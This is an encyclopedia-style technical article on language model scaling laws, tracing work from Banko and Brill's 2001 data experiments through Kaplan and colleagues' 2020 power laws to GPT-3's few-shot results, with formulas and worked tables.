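# Language model scaling laws and the 2020 scaling hypothesis

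## What a text predictor learns, and how the question of scale stood in 2019

Language model scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that relate how well a neural network predicts text to the size of the network, the amount of text it was trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known set in January 2020. That May, the company announced GPT-3, by a wide margin the largest neural network anyone had trained. Some observers drew a much broader conclusion from the two results together, known as the scaling hypothesis, which holds that enlarging such predictors would be enough to produce general intelligence.

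Both the measurements and the hypothesis had precedents going back to 2001. Following them takes a few definitions.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, and average about four characters in English. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to every other token. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

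A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. Training starts with parameters that give bad guesses. At each position in a real text, the training program checks the probability the network gave to the token that came next, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers, whereas ordinary supervised learning needs a person to label each example, such as by assigning a category to each photograph. Next-token prediction on a large body of text, done before any other training, is called pretraining, and a network that has had only pretraining is a base model.

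Predicting the next word well can draw on many kinds of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" takes some arithmetic, and that finishing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about literature. They also list "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to treat professors as men.

The score that training pushes down is the loss, short for cross-entropy loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was certain and right would score zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability on the true token approaches zero. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model reads a text of three tokens and gives the true ones probabilities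 of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1:

| Probability on the true token | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| Average | 1.461 | 2.107 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.461 (or 2^2.107), which is about 4.31. A model that spread its probability evenly over 4.31 tokens at every step would do exactly as well. The loss in nats is therefore also called log-perplexity. It is still the standard measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the same calculation to explain a chart of OpenAI's newest base models. Perplexity depends on how a model's designers split text into tokens, so the raw figures of two models with different vocabularies can't be compared directly.

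No model can bring the loss to zero on real text, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The irreducible loss is the part that would remain even with a perfect model.

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* measures it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The calculation takes the number of multiply-and-add steps in one pass through the network, doubles it because each step is two operations, triples the result to include the backward pass that works out the adjustments, and multiplies by the number of examples processed. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, this gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. An independent estimate based on the hardware and the number of days it ran gives 0.0058.

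### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Two quantities follow a power law when multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If doubling the training data multiplies the loss by 0.95, then the next doubling does so too, and the one after that. In symbols, with D for the amount of data and a and b for constants,

L = a × D^(−b)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

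log L = log a − b × log D.

That is the equation of a straight line with slope −b when log L is plotted against log D. On these log-log axes, each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, such as ten. The constant a sets the height of the line, and the exponent b sets its steepness.

A straight line is easy to extend, which is most of its appeal. It also means that each further reduction in loss of the same proportion takes a multiple of the data the last one took. If there is an irreducible loss E, the formula becomes L = E + a × D^(−b), and the curve looks straight while the second term dominates but flattens later. Points that fall on a line therefore don't show how large E is.

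### Prediction and reward

As of 2019, the most famous results in AI had come from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and adjusts so that rewarded actions become more likely. Unlike a text predictor, the system has no text containing the correct answer to learn from.

The landmark was AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by imitation, on 100,000 games by strong amateurs, as Quanta Magazine (2017) reported. AlphaGo Zero got only the rules. It played against itself, choosing moves by a search through possible continuations, and its network trained to predict both the moves that search chose and the winner of the game. A better network made the search stronger, so the next round of games gave it better targets. The program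 went on to beat the version that had defeated a world champion by 100 games to 0. (There is prediction inside this system as well, but what it predicts comes out of play that aims at winning.)

Quanta Magazine described learning without human knowledge as removing a primary limit on how smart machines could become. By contrast, GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in February 2019, learned entirely from human writing and was trained only to predict more of it. So a reader in 2019 had some reason to think that general intelligence would come from training on reward, and that text prediction would be a useful component at best. The big computing budgets also supported this view. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months, and estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860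 petaflop/s-days.

The deep learning researcher Yann LeCun offered a dissenting view, comparing intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The essayist Gwern Branwen used the same image in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), but conceded that learning from raw data had long been one of the field's weakest areas.

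### More data, predictable curves

The case for scale had started with a grammar checker. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001), two Microsoft researchers, asked how best to improve a program that chooses between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Before trying to refine the algorithms, they tested whether existing ones improved with far more text. Researchers in the field were then comparing methods on about a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, trained four simple learners on increasingly large portions of them, and tested the learners on newspaper text from a source excluded from the training set. Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, and was still rising at a billion words.

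Banko and Brill wrote that the field "may want to reconsider the trade-off" between spending on algorithms and spending on text. People often cite the paper as proof of a stronger claim, that more data beats better algorithms. Still, one of their side experiments showed the limits of a technique respected at the time, combining the votes of several learners. It helped on small training sets, gained little beyond a million words and made results worse on the largest sets.

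They also acknowledged that very few problems come with ready-made labels, as theirs did. Any well-edited text already shows whether "then" or "than" belongs in a given spot, so nobody had to annotate the billion labels by hand. When they let the learners label extra text for themselves, accuracy rose a little and then fell. Next-token prediction avoids this difficulty because every word in a text is something to predict, and the text always supplies the answer.

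Sixteen years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error changes with the amount of training data in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They used roughly 50 years' worth of processor time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they cut the training set into portions that doubled in size, searched for the best-fitting network at each size and plotted its error. In all four tasks, error fell as a power law in the size of the training set. They remarked that Banko and Brill's data appeared to follow a power law too.

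The exponents surprised them. Theory predicted a b of 0.5 or 1, but the real tasks gave values between about 0.07 and 0.35, with language modelling the lowest. For models predicting whole words the exponent was 0.0656, so doubling the data cut the loss by only about 4 percent. At that rate, halving the loss would take around 39,000 times as much data, whereas with an exponent of 0.5 it would take four times as much.

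Their other main finding, which bears more directly on the later dispute, was that different network designs moved the line up or down without changing its slope. Two-layer and four-layer versions of one recurrent design, and a third network with a different internal structure, all had almost exactly the same exponent on word prediction. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent. If this held in general, a better architecture would improve results once, while growth in data and model size would keep improving them. They saw this partly as a matter of risk, because progress in architecture depends on what they called "unreliable epiphany".

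The power law did not hold for very small datasets, however. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, the team expected error to level off at an irreducible floor, which they had seen in toy problems but not yet in real ones. The error of their largest language models also drifted above the power-law trend until more careful tuning brought it back to or near the trend, and such a drift is hard to distinguish from the start of a plateau.

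### The bitter lesson

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that provided the slogan for the argument for scale. He argued that 70 years of AI research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (Sutton, 2019). In his account, building in what researchers know about a problem helps at first and satisfies them personally, but progress then plateaus. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the handcrafted ones. His examples were chess, where deep search beat programs that encoded human understanding; Go, where the same thing happened 20 years later with self-play added; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat ones built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract; and computer vision.

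Sutton's evidence is a selection of historical examples, without measurements, and he does not claim that enlarging any particular system will be enough. He identifies search and learning as two classes of method that keep improving with more computation, and calls for systems "that can discover like we can". He does not mention language models, although GPT-2 had been released a month earlier, and he later became a critic of them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, within a week.

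### GPT-2

GPT-2, which Sutton did not mention, was the first model to make text prediction look like a general method. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four networks, ranging from 117 million parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. They used 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that at least three other users had, in effect, approved.

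They reasoned that the web is full of tasks already done. An article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, or someone may answer a question on a forum. A network that predicts such passages well enough has to produce the translation or the answer. They argued that training on all the text loses nothing in principle, because the supervised objective is the same prediction scored on only some of the tokens, so a perfect predictor of the whole text would also be perfect on those tokens. They still had to test whether real training gets anywhere near perfect prediction.

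OpenAI tested GPT-2 without adjusting its parameters for any task. The comparison figures below come from OpenAI's paper and its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). F1, BLEU and ROUGE all measure overlap with human reference answers, on a scale up to 100.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Missing common noun in a children's book | 93.3% | 85.7% earlier record; 96% humans |
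| Ambiguous references (Winograd schemas) | 70.7% | 63.7% earlier record; over 92% humans |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 59.2% earlier record; over 95% humans |
| Questions about a document (CoQA) | 55 F1 | 89 F1 humans |
| French to English | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 best system without paired texts |
| News summaries | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that look things up |

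GPT-2 set records only in the first three rows, where the test is close to plain text prediction. In the lower rows, its output is recognisable as an attempt at the task but is mostly poor. Radford and colleagues noticed that it often answered a "who" question with whatever name was in the document, and they called its performance far from usable in practice. Even the Winograd record is based on only 273 questions, so the seven-point gain amounts to about 19 more correct answers.

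GPT-2 was weak at translation and summarization, but it managed some of each with little relevant training. The team had filtered non-English pages out of the training text, and the model could still translate a little French. A later check found only 10 megabytes of French in the data, some 500 times less than researchers normally used. Adding "TL;DR:" after an article was enough to prompt a summary, and removing that hint lowered the score by 6.4 points. Copying from the training text explains little of the model's performance. When every test example that overlapped with that text was removed, the LAMBADA score fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. For translation and factual questions, the prompt included a few solved examples, a technique that became central with GPT-3.

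Larger networks performed clearly better. On LAMBADA, perplexity fell from 35.1 in the smallest network to 15.6, 10.9 and 8.6 in the three larger ones. GPT-2, the largest network, answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, which did no better than a program that gave the most common answer to each type of question. Radford and colleagues thought these trends were similar to those Hestness and colleagues had found, though noisier, and that they continued past a billion parameters. All four networks were still improving when training stopped.

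OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it expected further gains from more compute and data. Many people who followed the subject closely were less sure. Branwen, who soon became the best-known advocate of the scaling hypothesis, recalled in 2020 that the larger models other companies built after GPT-2 had made him think the gains from scale were starting to diminish. He had thought that by 100 billion parameters, further scaling might be hard to justify.

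## The power laws measured in January 2020

The GPT-2 study compared only four networks, too few to show the shape of a curve. In January 2020, another OpenAI team trained many more, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. They found that a few short formulas described the loss of nearly all of them (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*).

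### The experiment

Most of the networks were Transformers, the design GPT-2 also used. A Transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on information from the tokens before it, and a small ordinary network then processes the result at each position. The number of layers is the network's depth. Its width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. With the usual proportions,

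N ≈ 12 × depth × width²

so GPT-2, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, comes to about 1.5 billion.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves embeddings out of its parameter count because the results lined up better without them. Embeddings are the table that converts each vocabulary entry into a list of numbers. When they were counted, deeper networks seemed to beat shallower ones of the same size. When they were left out, networks of different depths fell on a single line, except for those with only one layer or extreme proportions.

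The team trained the models on WebText2, which added ten months of Reddit-linked pages to GPT-2's training set. It held 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million for testing. Besides N, they varied the amount of training text (from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion), the depth and width of the network, the number of tokens per update and the length of the context, which was usually 1,024 tokens. A standard run made 250,000 updates on about half a million tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset.

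To estimate compute, they counted operations as OpenAI's 2018 analysis had. With one multiply-and-add step per parameter, this comes to about 6N operations per training token:

C ≈ 6 × N × (tokens processed)

A standard run of a 1.5-billion-parameter network would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or 14 petaflop/s-days, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The formula ignores the part of attention's computation that grows with context length. That part was minor at 1,024 tokens, but it is too large to ignore at the long contexts of recent models, as Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*.

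### Three power laws and a joint equation

The loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was holding it back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050

For L(N), the team trained each network on all the text until its loss had almost stopped falling. For L(D), they trained one 36-layer network on subsets of the text and stopped when the loss on the test set no longer improved. L(C_min) is the lowest loss any network reached with a given amount of compute, measured in petaflop/s-days. The "min" refers to a correction for batch size. Training on very large batches of text wastes some compute, so the team converted each run's compute to the smaller amount it would have needed with small batches.

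The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents set how much each increase is worth:

| Quantity increased | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,100-fold |
| Data | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | about 1,000,000-fold |

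The last figure comes from solving k^(−0.050) = 1/2, which gives k = 2^20, or 1,048,576. These are poor returns by most standards, and Kaplan and colleagues said that returns diminish. But because the loss is a logarithm, a modest drop in it can be a large improvement in prediction. According to the formula, going from 150 million parameters to 1.5 billion lowers the loss from 2.74 to 2.30 nats, which reduces perplexity from about 15.5 to 10.

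None of the three formulas has an irreducible term. The team saw no bend at the upper end of any curve, though they knew one had to come. They calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters. They had no theory of why the formulas held. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the rigorous explanations developed since do not cover Transformers.

In practice, parameters and data both run short, so the team also fitted an equation for the two together:

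L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the equation reduces to a power law in N. With an unlimited network the first term vanishes and a power law in D remains. In between, the larger term dominates, and shrinking the smaller one gains little.

For a network of a billion parameters trained on 2.2 billion tokens, the equation gives a loss of 2.62. Making the network ten times larger lowers the loss only to 2.55, whereas ten times as much text lowers it to 2.37. Adding still more text would barely help this network, because even an infinite supply would give 2.32. The penalty for having too little text depends on the ratio N^0.74/D, so a network eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to avoid it. The equation fitted well except on the smallest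 dataset, 22 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates.

### Findings that favoured scale

Some of the paper's other results supported the scaling hypothesis more than the exponents did. One was that a network's shape hardly affected its loss. With N held fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 percent of that of a network with GPT-2's 48 layers. If this is right, researchers can build bigger networks without first looking for the ideal proportions.

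A difference of a few percent in loss is larger than it sounds. On curves this flat, lowering the loss by 3 percent takes nearly 50 percent more parameters, or about 80 percent more compute. Later studies have found that shape matters, but they disagree about which shape is best. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two networks of 1.01 billion parameters and finds the one with 36 layers consistently better than the one with 9. At around 7 billion parameters, Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found that a 64-layer network did worse than a slightly larger 32-layer one by 0.12 nats. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 shapes at sizes of up to 50 million parameters and found that the best depth rose roughly with the square root of the parameter count. These results are consistent if each size has a best depth somewhere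 in the middle and the loss rises fairly slowly on either side of it. The 2020 finding then holds as an approximation, since a poor shape raises the loss far less than a tenfold reduction in size does.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger networks learned more from each token. A larger network reached a given loss in fewer updates and with fewer tokens than a smaller one. The smallest network able to reach a given loss needed almost a hundred times as many tokens as a very large one.

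The improvement carried over to other kinds of text. The team trained only on WebText2 but also measured the loss on Wikipedia, two collections of books and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. Loss on these was somewhat higher than on WebText2, by a nearly constant amount, and fell in parallel as the networks grew. It depended almost entirely on the network's WebText2 loss, regardless of depth or training time, so the gains did not come from learning quirks of the Reddit-recommended pages in WebText2.

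*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this over a much wider range of models. It compared more than 6,000 model checkpoints and found that the relation between loss on one body of text and loss on another depended mostly on the pretraining data. Model size had almost no effect on this relation, and neither did replacing the Transformer with a quite different architecture. Two models trained to the same loss on the same text will therefore do about equally well on other text.

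The comparison with LSTMs is harder to reconcile with the idea that only scale matters. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older, recurrent design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Given the same data, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens, where a good prediction may depend on something hundreds of tokens back. Transformers' predictions kept improving with size at almost every position in the context.

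Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that a change of design moved the line up or down without altering its slope. That seems to be wrong for the change from LSTM to Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs with fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one target loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the gap widens with scale. Yet when they undid several later refinements to the Transformer, the slope stayed nearly the same. These results complicate the case for both sides of the later dispute, because most inventions since 2017 look like one-off improvements, as Hestness and colleagues would have predicted, but at least one increased the benefit of scaling.

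Beck and colleagues tested xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and it reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer at every compute budget they tried. The 2020 result therefore doesn't rule out recurrent networks in general.

### How to spend a compute budget

The most practical result was advice on allocation. Because compute is roughly 6N times the number of tokens processed, anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network trained briefly and a smaller one trained for longer. To find the best choice, Kaplan and colleagues fitted one more equation, with S standing for the number of updates:

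L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The exponent on S is ten times the exponent on N, so the term in S shrinks quickly with more training, while the term in N shrinks slowly with size and soon accounts for nearly all of the loss. For a network of a billion parameters after 100,000 updates, the term in N is 2.35 nats and the term in S is only 0.05. Doubling either N or S would double the compute, but doubling N lowers the loss by 0.12 nats and doubling S lowers it by only 0.02.

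*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that the best network size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the network should be about five times larger (10^0.73 ≈ 5.4) and process about twice as much text (10^0.27 ≈ 1.9). The best size was 1.3 billion parameters for one petaflop/s-day, about 7 billion for ten, and about 37 billion for a hundred.

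Networks were normally trained until they had almost stopped improving, but Kaplan and colleagues advised stopping when the loss was still about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle. They calculated that, compared with training to within 2 percent of that level, a network 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute. A network anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the ideal size needed at most 20 percent more compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

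*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended putting most of a growing compute budget into parameters, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion.

### Images, video and mathematics

Kaplan and colleagues did not know how much of this was specific to language. In October 2020, many of the same researchers reported tests on other kinds of data in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They turned images into sequences of tokens, with separate tokens for each pixel's red, green and blue values, and trained Transformers to predict the next token. They did the same with compressed video, images paired with captions, and automatically generated school-style mathematics problems.

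The loss again fell smoothly, but the curves now bent visibly towards a floor, so the formula needed an irreducible term:

L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0 / x)^α

where x is parameters or compute. Henighan and colleagues read the two parts in terms of information theory. L_∞ estimates the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would defeat even a perfect model. The rest estimates how far the model's probabilities still are from the true ones. Some of their fits, with the floor in nats per token:

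| Material | Floor (from the fit to N) | Exponent for N | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | not yet measurable | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

For 8 × 8 images, networks of about a billion parameters came close to the floor and were nearly perfect models of those images. Language had the smallest exponents in the table and showed no floor, even with the results for GPT-3 included. The mathematics row is a reason for caution about fitted floors. Each problem has one right answer, so the true entropy is zero, but the fit to model size gave a floor of 0.28 and the fit to compute gave 0.14.

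The best network size grew with compute, C, as roughly C^0.7 for every type of data, which surprised the team. The best shape varied, and the networks that worked best for images and mathematics were about ten times deeper, relative to their width, than those that worked best for language.

In the first of two side experiments on the practical value of a lower loss, Henighan and colleagues took networks trained to predict 32 × 32 images, replaced the final layer and trained them further to name the object in each picture. Above about 10 million parameters, the loss on predicting pixels was flattening out, but classification error kept falling as a power law as the networks grew. They inferred that the "last few bits" of the loss contain much of the important information about an image, so larger networks may keep improving in useful ways even when the loss has nearly stopped falling. They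 also allowed for another explanation, that pretraining simply keeps a large network from overfitting the labelled pictures.

The mathematics experiment was less encouraging because size itself gave networks no special ability to extrapolate. The team trained networks on problems generated at difficulty levels 3 to 10, then tested them on levels up to 19. Larger networks did better on the harder problems, but only because they had reached a lower training loss. Networks of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on problems beyond the training range.

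### From English to Python

In February 2021 OpenAI researchers put a number on how much learning from one kind of text helps with another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained Transformers on English and then fine-tuned them, which means continuing the training on a smaller specialised dataset, in this case code in the programming language Python. For comparison, they trained networks of the same sizes on Python alone. They then asked how much extra Python a network without pretraining would need in order to match the pretrained one, and called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed another power law:

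D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters. In one example, a network of 40 million parameters saw 300,000 characters of Python, and its English pretraining was worth roughly a thousand times that much in addition.

Since the exponent on N is about twice the exponent on D_F, making the network ten times larger helped about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. When the supply of Python was small and fixed, networks trained on it alone soon stopped benefiting from extra parameters, while pretrained ones kept improving. This result matters for the scaling hypothesis because most tasks have little data of their own, and it suggests that a large enough general predictor can make up for some of the shortage.

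Pretraining could also hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained networks ended up worse than networks trained only on Python, even after far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and did not know whether it would affect large networks. They tested only transfer from English to Python, including a variant that mixed other programming languages into the pretraining text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a "transfer gap" to the formula, which represents the part of a new task's difficulty that no amount of pretraining on other material would remove.

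### Loss and tasks

All the laws in the January 2020 paper describe the loss. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether a network with a lower loss was better at translating, answering questions or reasoning, and they left open whether further drops in the loss would improve results on useful language tasks. They guessed that a smooth curve could conceal abrupt changes in ability, much as steady economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

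Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3 models, ranging from very small to 175 billion parameters, who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones treated both questions as asking for a president but put most of their probability on George Washington each time, and only the largest answered both correctly. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly with model size across the whole range.

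## GPT-3 and learning a task from examples in the prompt

Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss makes a network better at anything useful. In May 2020 another OpenAI team, with several of the same members, tested this by training GPT-3, a network more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and running it through dozens of language tests. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-3 could often do a task after reading a few solved examples, with no further training, and that larger networks usually gained more from the examples than small ones did.

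### Design and training

GPT-3 is a Transformer with 175 billion parameters, in 96 layers with a width of 12,288. Its design is almost identical to GPT-2's, except that attention in alternate layers reaches only nearby tokens, which saves computation. It can process 2,048 tokens at a time. The team also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained each of the eight models on about 300 billion tokens of text so that differences between them would reflect size.

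Most of that text came from Common Crawl. The team cut 45 terabytes of it to 570 gigabytes by removing near-duplicates and using a classifier that favoured pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books. They then added WebText2, two collections of books and English Wikipedia, and sampled some of the better sources more often. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 93 percent of the words were English.

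Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The split between model size and data followed the January advice, which later work found to favour size too heavily. GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier network of 355 million parameters, took about as much computation to train as the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but used nearly seven times as much text.

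The loss kept falling on schedule. Henighan and colleagues give the formula fitted to the GPT-3 runs, with C in petaflop/s-days:

L = (C / (3.47 × 10^8))^(−0.048) = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The power law in the GPT-3 paper gives a loss of 2.57 nats per token for one petaflop/s-day of training compute and 1.73 for 3,640, a drop in perplexity from about 13 to 5.7. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to much smaller networks gives 1.76 for the larger budget, although they measured loss on somewhat different text. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the power law when they extended the compute range by another two orders of magnitude.

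### Zero, one or a few examples

Until then, the standard way to apply a language model to a task was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples. The GPT-3 team left the parameters alone and put everything about the task into the prompt. One of their tests asked the model to recover a word after someone had inserted random symbols between its letters. A prompt for such a task might look like this:

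```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.
r!e.c/i p.e = recipe
m/o.u!n t.a/i!n = mountain
w.i!n/d o.w =
```

In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only the instruction and the final, unsolved line. The one-shot setting adds one solved example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit in the 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. The model then continues the text as it would any other. For multiple-choice questions, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, usually adjusting for their length.

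On the symbol test GPT-3 got 8 percent of words right with no examples, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with a hundred. The 13-billion-parameter version reached only 27 percent with the same hundred examples. The table shows how accuracy (in percent) changed on four other tests between the zero-shot and few-shot settings:

| Test | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
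| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 42.7 → 22.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
| Analogies from the SAT college entrance exam | 35.6 → 30.5 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 1.8 → 5.5 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |

In the top two rows, examples lowered the smallest network's score and raised the largest one's, which is good evidence that the ability to use examples grew with size. The other rows are harder to interpret. On WebQuestions, the gain from examples grew from 4 points to 27, but examples roughly tripled the score of both the smallest and largest networks, so the larger gain may mostly reflect how much more the large network knew. On TriviaQA, the gain shrank between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy,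 but Brown and colleagues warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

In LAMBADA, examples also show the model what form the answer should take. A passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so a language model also assigns probability to other sensible continuations. The few-shot version turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank question and included a series of solved ones to make the one-word format clear. With only one example, models of every size scored lower than with none.

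### Strong and weak scores

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Harder school science questions (ARC Challenge) | 51.5% | 78.5% |
| High-school reading exams (RACE-h) | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, round 3) | 40.2% | 48.3% |
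| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 76.1% |

The LAMBADA result countered critics' argument that small recent gains on that test were a sign that scaling was reaching its limits. The previous best system on TriviaQA had been fine-tuned for the task and could search 21 million documents, whereas GPT-3 relied only on its parameters. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 with 32 examples per task beat BERT-Large, a 2018 network that scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. GPT-3 still scored 17 points below the best fine-tuned system.

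In arithmetic, accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. These are the few-shot scores, with 50 solved problems in the prompt:

| Digits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 98.9% |
| Three | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Four | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Five | 9–10% | 9–10% |

The 13-billion-parameter network solved two-digit problems only about half the time and anything harder less than 10 percent of the time. To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, the team searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2,000 subtraction problems, and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which also looks more like calculation than recall.

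People had trouble telling GPT-3's news stories from real ones. The team showed about 80 Americans a mix of real news stories and stories of around 200 words that GPT-3 had written from a headline and subtitle. The readers judged correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right 76 percent of the time when the stories came from the smallest network, and 86 percent when they came from a deliberately bad one.

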